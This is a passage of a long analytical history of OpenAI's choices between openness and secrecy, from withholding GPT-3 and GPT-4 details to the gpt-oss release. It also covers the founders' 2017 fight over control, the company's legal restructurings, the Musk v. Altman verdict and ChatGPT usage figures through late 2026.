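Competition can also lead a company to release its work. In August 2022 a London company, Stability AI, released the weights of an image generator called Stable Diffusion, and many programmers began building on it. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". In the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, he said he expected the release to discourage other developers from giving away similarly capable models and to make it harder for start-ups to raise money (quoted in Willison, 2026).

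His colleagues were as blunt in texts to each other that year. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability", according to Heath. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, wanted to bring the technology "to as many people as possible", with the long-term aim of keeping OpenAI's lead and "reducing competition". She objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to release a similar one.

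In 2015 the founders wanted to share AI so that many developers would have systems of similar strength, whereas in 2022 Altman wanted to share a second-rate model so that fewer developers would try to compete. Both aims can lead to the same release, and people who downloaded the free model would have benefited either way. But a developer with Altman's motive will release only what its competitors are about to give away, and will stop once those competitors are gone.

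The plan is also evidence that safety was not the main reason for keeping GPT-3 closed, since by October 2022 Altman was ready to let anyone download an equivalent. OpenAI may have concluded that GPT-3 was fairly harmless after watching people use it for more than two years, and iterative deployment is meant to allow that kind of learning. But the argument Altman is quoted as making to the board is about rivals and their funding.

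OpenAI did not release such a model. ChatGPT came out the next month, and its success gave the company much more to protect.

### GPT-4: a report without the recipe

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. The report gave the model's results on school and professional exams and described at length the risks OpenAI had tested for. But it left out the model's size and design, the hardware and compute OpenAI had used, the data, and the training method. OpenAI briefly explained that it did this because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It had not mentioned competition when it held back GPT-2 or GPT-3.

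Musk's lawsuit overstates how much OpenAI withheld. In the complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, his lawyers say that the defendants "publicly released no report or code", but OpenAI did release a report. The lawyers also say that OpenAI published openly until it reached "the threshold of AGI" and then began to lock the technology down "for personal gain". That dates the change too late, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights from 2020. Neowin's *OpenAI is finally releasing an open weight model* points out that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was available only through OpenAI's own interface or its API.

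OpenAI had already withheld models, but in 2023 it also began withholding the details of how it built them. This calls for a different safety argument. A fraudster who downloads a model's weights can strip out the safeguards and write phishing emails, so it makes sense to withhold the weights from him, but knowing how many weights there are doesn't help him. The details are useful only to developers who can spend many millions on training a model. Withholding the details from these developers makes people safer if some of them are careless, which was Sutskever's worry in 2016. But they are also OpenAI's competitors, so a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to keep the same secrets.

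One way to separate the motives is to look at facts that would help the public a good deal and rivals only a little, such as the amount of compute. Governments could have used that figure to judge how fast AI was growing, while a rival would have learned roughly how much to spend but not how to spend it. OpenAI withheld the figure, though it said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on balancing secrecy against scientific openness. That would be a reasonable compromise if the advisers were independent.

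The day after GPT-4's launch, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI was withholding details of the model mainly because of competition. GPT-4 had been hard to develop, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason," but he expected it to become more important than competition. Asked about OpenAI's original openness, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extraordinarily powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

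When Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, he had already told his co-founders almost the same thing in 2016. He thought then that OpenAI should share everything at first and share less as AI improved, and by 2023 it had done that. If he was wrong about anything, it was letting the public believe that the openness would last. His 2016 email did not mention competition, though, which he gave as a reason for secrecy in 2023.

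Because OpenAI withheld its training details, other researchers also had a harder time verifying its results. A model that does well on a law exam may have learned to reason about law, or it may have seen the questions during training. OpenAI reported its own checks for exam questions in the training data, but nobody else could repeat them without that data.

### "The wrong side of history"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best published results on reasoning and that anyone could use for free. Eleven days later, in a Reddit question-and-answer session, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2025).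 He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, after Sutskever had left, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was leaning toward open-sourcing. He did not say that the safety concerns had been mistaken. The timing suggests that he was responding to DeepSeek. Once a strong model is available for free, a company that withholds a similar one protects nobody and loses the programmers who want to run AI on their own machines.

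On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release a language model with open weights. "We've been thinking about this for a long time but other priorities took precedence," he wrote, according to VentureBeat. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion. In July Altman postponed the release so that OpenAI could run more safety tests.

OpenAI released the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it tried to make the larger one dangerous by giving it extra training in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. OpenAI found that even this version stayed below the level that its safety policy classed as high risk. This is a better test than anything OpenAI did before releasing GPT-2, because it covers what people might turn the model into as well as how the model behaves as released.

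The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI had released something like the model Altman described to the board in 2022, almost three years later. The licence allows people to alter the models and sell what they build. OpenAI also published details of the design. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, but only four of them process any given piece of text. The model therefore uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

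OpenAI's licence covers only the models' weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2025), and the company published no peer-reviewed paper about them. The models handle only text, and Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* notes that anyone who wanted to work with images, video or voice still had to use OpenAI's commercial models. The open-weight models were also weaker than the best reasoning models OpenAI was selling. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI launched its new frontier model, GPT-5, which was available only through hosted access.

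| Model | Size and design | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Public | Described, but mostly not shared | Public after nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Public | Described, but not shared | Secret |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Public | Described only in outline | Public at once |

In Fortune (2025), Altman said the release was meant "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and that he was excited for the world to build on open AI from the United States. Both reasons may be sincere, and the second is about competition with China. The release lost OpenAI little revenue, since most people who insisted on running a model themselves were never going to subscribe to ChatGPT and already had DeepSeek's models. These were OpenAI's first open language models since GPT-2. Fortune called them its first open models since then, but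 in 2022 OpenAI had released the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model that was unlikely to help anyone build a rival to ChatGPT, and it still listed Whisper among its open models in 2026.

### Open weights since August 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI released versions of both gpt-oss models that check whether messages break a set of rules, announcing them in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A gaming forum, for instance, could write a policy against discussing cheats, and the model would read the policy and sort the posts. The release fit well with the Charter, in which OpenAI had said that sharing safety work would matter more as it published less of its other work.

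OpenAI has more recently put its effort into hosted models. Between late September and early November 2026, it announced versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, none with open weights. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported the first results for the company's own AI chip, using the year-old gpt-oss-120b as a test case. An open model suits that purpose because other chip makers can run it too. On 6 December, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026), the cheapest OpenAI model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was gpt-oss-20b. The newest was GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, which cost about 67 times as much per word of input and did not have open weights.

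By then OpenAI had a much stronger safety case for keeping its best models closed than in 2019, when GPT-2 could write a plausible phishing email about half the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed the Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI released Astra's weights, anyone with enough computers could remove the safeguards and attack hospitals or banks, and the victims would have no time to repair the previously unknown flaws.

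OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its most powerful hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Because OpenAI hosts the model, it can give some customers more capabilities than others, and it decides who counts as trusted. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and had to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that they were safe. Selling Astra widely while restricting its hacking abilities serves both purposes.

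### The cryptography statement of December 2026

OpenAI's most recent decision to withhold something concerns a discovery rather than a model. On 5 December 2026 it issued a joint statement with Anthropic, the rival company that makes the AI model Claude. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models when they discovered, independently of the other company, mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

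Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In the statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They also did not name the affected algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke.

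Anthropic, by contrast, had published two attacks in July that its researchers found with Claude. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained both in detail because neither affected any system in use. So the companies still publish attacks on cryptography, but they withhold those that affect systems people depend on.

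Safety explains this better than competition does. The two companies know exactly what is wrong, but they still don't expect to finish moving all their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank will probably take longer. If the companies had published the methods, a skilled attacker might have been ready within days. The balance argument fails here because giving everyone the same knowledge would help attackers at once and defenders only months later. Brockman had described this exception to Wired in 2016, when he wrote that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

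The two companies are fierce competitors. A secret they both hold gives them little advantage over each other, but it does give them one over everyone else. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a method that lets an AI find such weaknesses would be valuable to a laboratory in China. The secrecy about timelines is harder to explain as protection for the public, because an attacker can't break a cipher by knowing when someone else broke it. The dates might help a rival judge how good the unreleased models are, though they might also help a foreign intelligence service estimate how soon its own models will get the same result.

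The companies defended the research itself by pointing out that people come to trust cryptography after it survives repeated attempts to break it. For most of the field's modern history, anyone with enough skill could make such an attempt and publish the result. OpenAI and Anthropic are now strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A university cryptographer who wants to check how serious the weaknesses are will have to start without the name of the algorithm and without help from the companies' AI.

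## How the cost of computing and the fight over control changed OpenAI

OpenAI's founders planned a non-profit that would rely on donations and share its research. By the summer of 2017, they believed it needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. They agreed fairly quickly that it should become a company, but then fought over who would control it.

### The price of staying competitive

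At first OpenAI could be choosy about where it got its computing. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that it "evangelize" Microsoft's products. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that this made him "feel nauseous". Within four days Microsoft had dropped the condition and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time.

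On 12 June 2017 Ilya Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI would soon need much more computing power. Until recently, he wrote, a big cluster of machines had let its owner run many experiments but had not made any single experiment run faster, so a university could do the same kind of experiment as Google, only fewer of them. Then engineers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. A university with one machine could no longer do such an experiment. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

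OpenAI had already run into this with Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Its program was learning a simplified version with one player per side, and every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many graphics chips within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way" to stop compute from holding them back.

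A month later, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Musk's donations to OpenAI, $38 million in all, would have paid for about two years of this spending. But Sutskever wanted to increase spending on hardware exponentially, and he thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, already had about 100,000 GPUs.

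Early in 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that big clusters mattered less than ideas. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once their computers were fast enough, as physicists would if they had a big enough particle accelerator. Physicists have managed to fund accelerators and stay open. European governments share the cost of CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that has the largest accelerator, and its scientists publish their results. Nine days after Sutskever's email, Brockman listed a "Government project" as the last stage of OpenAI's path, but he put two question marks in place of a date.

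Sutskever's plan also conflicted with the balance argument, which needs many AIs of about the same strength. He wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up that was in merger talks with OpenAI. He may have meant OpenAI to use its lead to share AI fairly, since he wrote of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". But everyone else would have to rely on the good intentions of whoever ran OpenAI.

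The company has since raised far more than his $10 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, puts the total from investors at more than $180 billion. That money pays for staff and other expenses as well as hardware. Still, it is 180 times the sum the founders announced in 2015, and it has not been enough to make OpenAI self-supporting. Its losses were widening in August 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

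### Why a poor, open laboratory can help its rivals

Donations suit a laboratory whose costs stay roughly the same. An investor has a reason to put in more money each time the laboratory's prospects improve, but a donor doesn't get richer when it does well. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

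Investors usually want a company to have something customers can't get for free, so needing capital discourages openness even if nobody is worried about misuse. OpenAI briefly considered raising money through an initial coin offering, in which it would have sold computing in advance through digital tokens. Members of its safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the sale because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

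At the end of January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a chart showing how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the most productive universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Karpathy warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research could make this worse, because Google could use the ideas on far more machines.

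Sutskever's figures from the previous summer show how large the effect could be. If OpenAI, with 600 GPUs, found a trick that made every chip twice as useful and kept it secret, Google Brain would have 83 times OpenAI's computing power instead of 167 times. If OpenAI published the trick, the ratio would return to 167, because Google would gain the equivalent of another 100,000 GPUs and OpenAI would gain 600.

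Secrecy wouldn't let the poorer laboratory catch up in this example, because its rival would still have 83 times as much computing power. Karpathy thought OpenAI needed a source of money on Google's scale, and he didn't recommend secrecy. He wrote that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding compute, and that Google's parent company could easily afford this because it earned about $20 billion a year. His argument also depends on the premise that helping Google does harm, and someone who trusted Google as much as OpenAI would have no reason to object to helping it.

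He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla's cars drive themselves, Tesla would sell more cars, and the profits would pay for research. This suited both Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, and Musk, who ran it. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that no other path "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even this one would probably fail.

OpenAI was running its experiments on Google's computers. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move them to Microsoft's. Nine days later, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

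Musk was right about how much money OpenAI needed, but a laboratory needs billions a year only if it intends to build the most capable AI itself. With tens of millions, OpenAI could have studied safety, tested other companies' models or published useful tools. It had ruled out such a supporting role in its Charter that spring.

### The 2017 negotiation

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been the right form at the start but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Musk had already written that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

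By late August they were discussing who would run the new company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept Musk having near-full control at first if he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and that Musk's initial control would end after two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders. Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

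The talks continued. In early September Brockman told Zilis that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the equity. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats between them. He wrote that this would "unequivocally" give him initial control, but that "this will change quickly" because the board would grow to 12 people or, more likely, 16. With 16 members, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

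Musk's control might not have changed quickly, because the same email required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one. A board of seven would have needed six votes to add a director, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept it at seven, where he had a majority. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would have kept them in the minority. Musk thought such calculations hardly mattered, since in his experience boards of good, smart people were reasonable and a single vote almost never decided anything.

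A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email called "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job.

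They wrote that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis would create one at DeepMind, and they shared his fear. They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had tried to reassure them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

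They were almost as blunt with Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They meant that they didn't know what he really wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They also blamed themselves for thinking about their own financial returns and neglecting the question of control.

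Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and OpenAI kept it for another year and a half.

Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over their own shares and seats, so they were not neutral judges of either man. But they were taking a risk, since they thought they might lose both partners. Their argument about Musk also holds whatever his character. Even an honest man could change his mind once he had power, or lose the company to someone worse, and the structure they objected to would have allowed either.

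### Sharing a product and sharing control

Their email raises a problem that the founding sentence does not address. The sentence is about who should have AI and whose will it should serve, but giving everyone a product does not give them control over the company that makes it. Suppose Musk had won control of OpenAI in 2017 and kept it completely open, so that anyone could download each model on the day it was finished. Everyone would have had the same AI, but Musk would still have decided what to train the next model to do, when to release it, and whether to keep releasing models at all.

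Control of OpenAI mattered less while the founders thought ideas were the main constraint on AI progress, because anyone who disliked OpenAI's behaviour could have used its published ideas to build a rival. As computing became more expensive, nearly everyone lost that option. A dissatisfied user can keep running an old open-weight model but cannot afford to train its successor. The fight over control was therefore partly a result of the cost of computing, because the founders were now designing one of the few organisations that might be able to pay for it.

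People can also share control of a laboratory without receiving its product. A hundred governments could jointly own one, vote on all its major decisions and never release its AI. That would protect better against a dictator than a laboratory that gave away its models but had one owner, though it would not give any individual an AI to extend their will. Brockman and Sutskever asked for much less than this. A board of 16 people would have met their condition that nobody should have absolute control, but the rest of humanity would have had no more say than under the five-person board Altman proposed in 2015.

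Competition reduces the problem. If six companies make equally good models, a customer who distrusts one owner can switch to another. But switching gives customers influence mainly over things the companies compete on, such as price and quality. All six might still refuse to release their strongest models, and customers couldn't get them by switching.

### Musk's departure

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, three weeks after Karpathy's email. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI. But on 25 March Zilis had to remind him that he was still technically a director and should send a one-line resignation, which she suggested he date from 20 February.

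Eight years later, the two sides gave a court different reasons for Musk's departure. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk testified that his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped the funding when they refused, tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla and then left it for dead. The emails support much of Altman and Brockman's account of control, money and Tesla. They also show that everyone involved, including Musk, favoured a for-profit in the summer of 2017, so their dispute at that time was over its terms.

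### Three legal forms

The original non-profit had no owners. Its board controlled it, and nobody could take a profit. Musk's influence came mostly from the money he gave, and he could use it by threatening to stop donating, as he did in September 2017.

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP. "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit," OpenAI wrote in the draft announcement. The new company was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could receive a return only up to a fixed limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the limits belonged to the nonprofit.

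The non-profit's board also controlled the company. Investors had a chance of a very large return but, on paper, almost no power. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman because it had lost confidence in his candour. Within five days he was back, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their seats. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) attributes this to pressure from Microsoft and the employees. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but Microsoft supplied the computers and most of the staff threatened to leave. Musk's 2017 remark about the ability to leave proved truer than Brockman and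 Sutskever had thought.

OpenAI completed its next reorganisation in October 2025, after negotiating for almost a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. At the time, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

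| Form | Who controls it on paper | Who can profit | Who else has had leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit (2015) | Its board | Nobody | Musk, through his donations |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | The non-profit's board | Investors and staff up to a limit, then the non-profit | Microsoft and the staff |
| Public benefit corporation (2025) | The OpenAI Foundation | All shareholders, including the Foundation | Microsoft, other investors and the staff |

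The Foundation holds 26% of the company, and in an ordinary company the other shareholders could easily outvote it. Its control therefore depends on special governance rights. Murray and Andhov conclude that it controls the company in form, but that OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". The events of 2023 support this conclusion, because the non-profit had stronger formal powers then and still could not enforce its decision. The company's legal duty to its mission may restrain it somewhat, but a duty to consider everybody's interests leaves its directors a lot of room to decide what those interests are.

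Ending the profit caps also changed how much of the gain would go to the non-profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps had limited investors and staff to a combined $200 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $800 billion under the caps, but would get $260 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out only $150 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, but would now get $39 billion. The new arrangement is therefore better for the non-profit if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse if AGI proves as valuable as the founders expected. OpenAI had designed the caps for that second case, predicting in its 2019 draft that success would bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

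### Musk v. Altman

Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company on 6 March 2019, giving him a chance to object before it was public. Musk's recorded response, after the news was out, was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In October 2022 he read that OpenAI was worth $20 billion and texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch." Musk, who was by then running a competitor, xAI, sued in a California court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August.

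Two of the claims that Musk brought reached the jury. One was breach of charitable trust, which alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The other claim was unjust enrichment. Musk said that he had donated $38 million to a charity and that they had turned it into a business worth some $800 billion. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake is worth about $30 billion.

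Musk asked the court to award up to $150 billion to charity and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman removed from the board. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. He confronted Brockman with a journal entry in which Brockman had described setting up a company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, as long as he controlled it. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control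 of any one person", however good that person's intentions. This matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017, although they were also worried about Altman.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, so his claims had to date from about August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the profit caps were removed. This argument has some merit, since a company with limited profits under a charity's control is quite different from one without limits. But he had known since 2019 that investors would own part of OpenAI, and he had called the whole thing a bait and switch before Microsoft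 made that investment.

The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and said the evidence was strong enough for her to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, so they never considered whether Altman and Brockman had misused a charity's assets.

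To rule on the merits of Musk's claim, the court would have had to decide whether his exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and whether the two men later broke it. It would not have had to decide whether OpenAI should publish its models. OpenAI's founding document and its 2018 Charter both left it room to withhold work, so Murray and Andhov go too far when they write that its charter committed it to making its technology open source. They argue more convincingly that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to keep a charity to its purpose. Musk had a rival company and an old grievance, and the court decided the case on when he filed, without reaching the merits.

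Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Goldman reports that the judge warned an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

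### Selling shares to the public

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". In November Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

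A listing would let the public buy shares in OpenAI and give the company another way to pay for computing. It would spread ownership far more widely than in 2015, when nobody could own any of OpenAI. But at the $852 billion valuation that AP gives, $1,000 would buy a little over a billionth of the company. If all the shares carried equal votes, about 426 million people with that stake would have to vote together to outvote everyone else, and the Foundation's special rights might still let it overrule them.

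## What people had been given by late 2026

Most people will deal with OpenAI as users rather than shareholders. Altman wrote in *Our principles*, his statement of 26 April 2026, that power in the future could belong to "a small handful of companies" or be "held in a decentralized way by people". He said OpenAI aimed to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible.

He expected to do this mainly through hosted access. He wrote that users should be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks "with our services", and that OpenAI would have to build huge amounts of infrastructure to make AI cheap enough for everyone. The only weights he mentioned were GPT-2's. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he didn't offer a variety of competing providers as an alternative to a few powerful companies. This is a large change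 from 2015. If OpenAI were the only AI company and gave all eight billion people the same chatbot, AI would be in as many hands as possible, but every copy would have the same flaws, and OpenAI could change or switch off all of them at once. The copies could not keep one another or OpenAI in check.

Altman also wrote that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with new dangers such as engineered pathogens. If a model became good at designing viruses, for example, OpenAI might restrict what everyone could do with it. This caveat is much like the words "as is possible safely" in the launch-day version of the founding sentence. Altman promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed.

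### One person in seven

OpenAI has come closest to its 2015 claim in the number of people who use its AI. On 31 July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had passed a billion active users. On 2 November, Adam Fry, who runs its consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg reported that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* and ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) repeated the figure.

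About one person in seven uses ChatGPT in a given week, and about one in eighty pays for it. Paid use is growing faster than free use. According to DoNews, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in February, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. But a weekly count doesn't measure how much people get, because someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who has AI agents working all day.

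People who pay more also get better models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it did not offer the model to free users, logged-out users, or subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In March it had given free and Go users a small reasoning model, GPT-5.4 mini, for difficult questions. Subscribers to more expensive plans got the full GPT-5.4 Thinking and switched to the mini only when they had used up their allowance.

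The worldwide totals hide differences between countries. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, although people there can use Chinese models instead. A subscription costing $20 a month would take more than a fifth of the income of someone living on $3 a day. The same model may also behave differently from place to place, because OpenAI sometimes adapts its models to local laws. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promised to be open about significant changes like these, especially where they might affect human rights.

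### The gap between open and closed models

Evenness is harder to measure than breadth, but one measure is how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from different tests into a single score. The original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones and scored 8 points lower on average, a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

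The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, launched three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Each score could be off by several points, so the average lag is more reliable than any one comparison.

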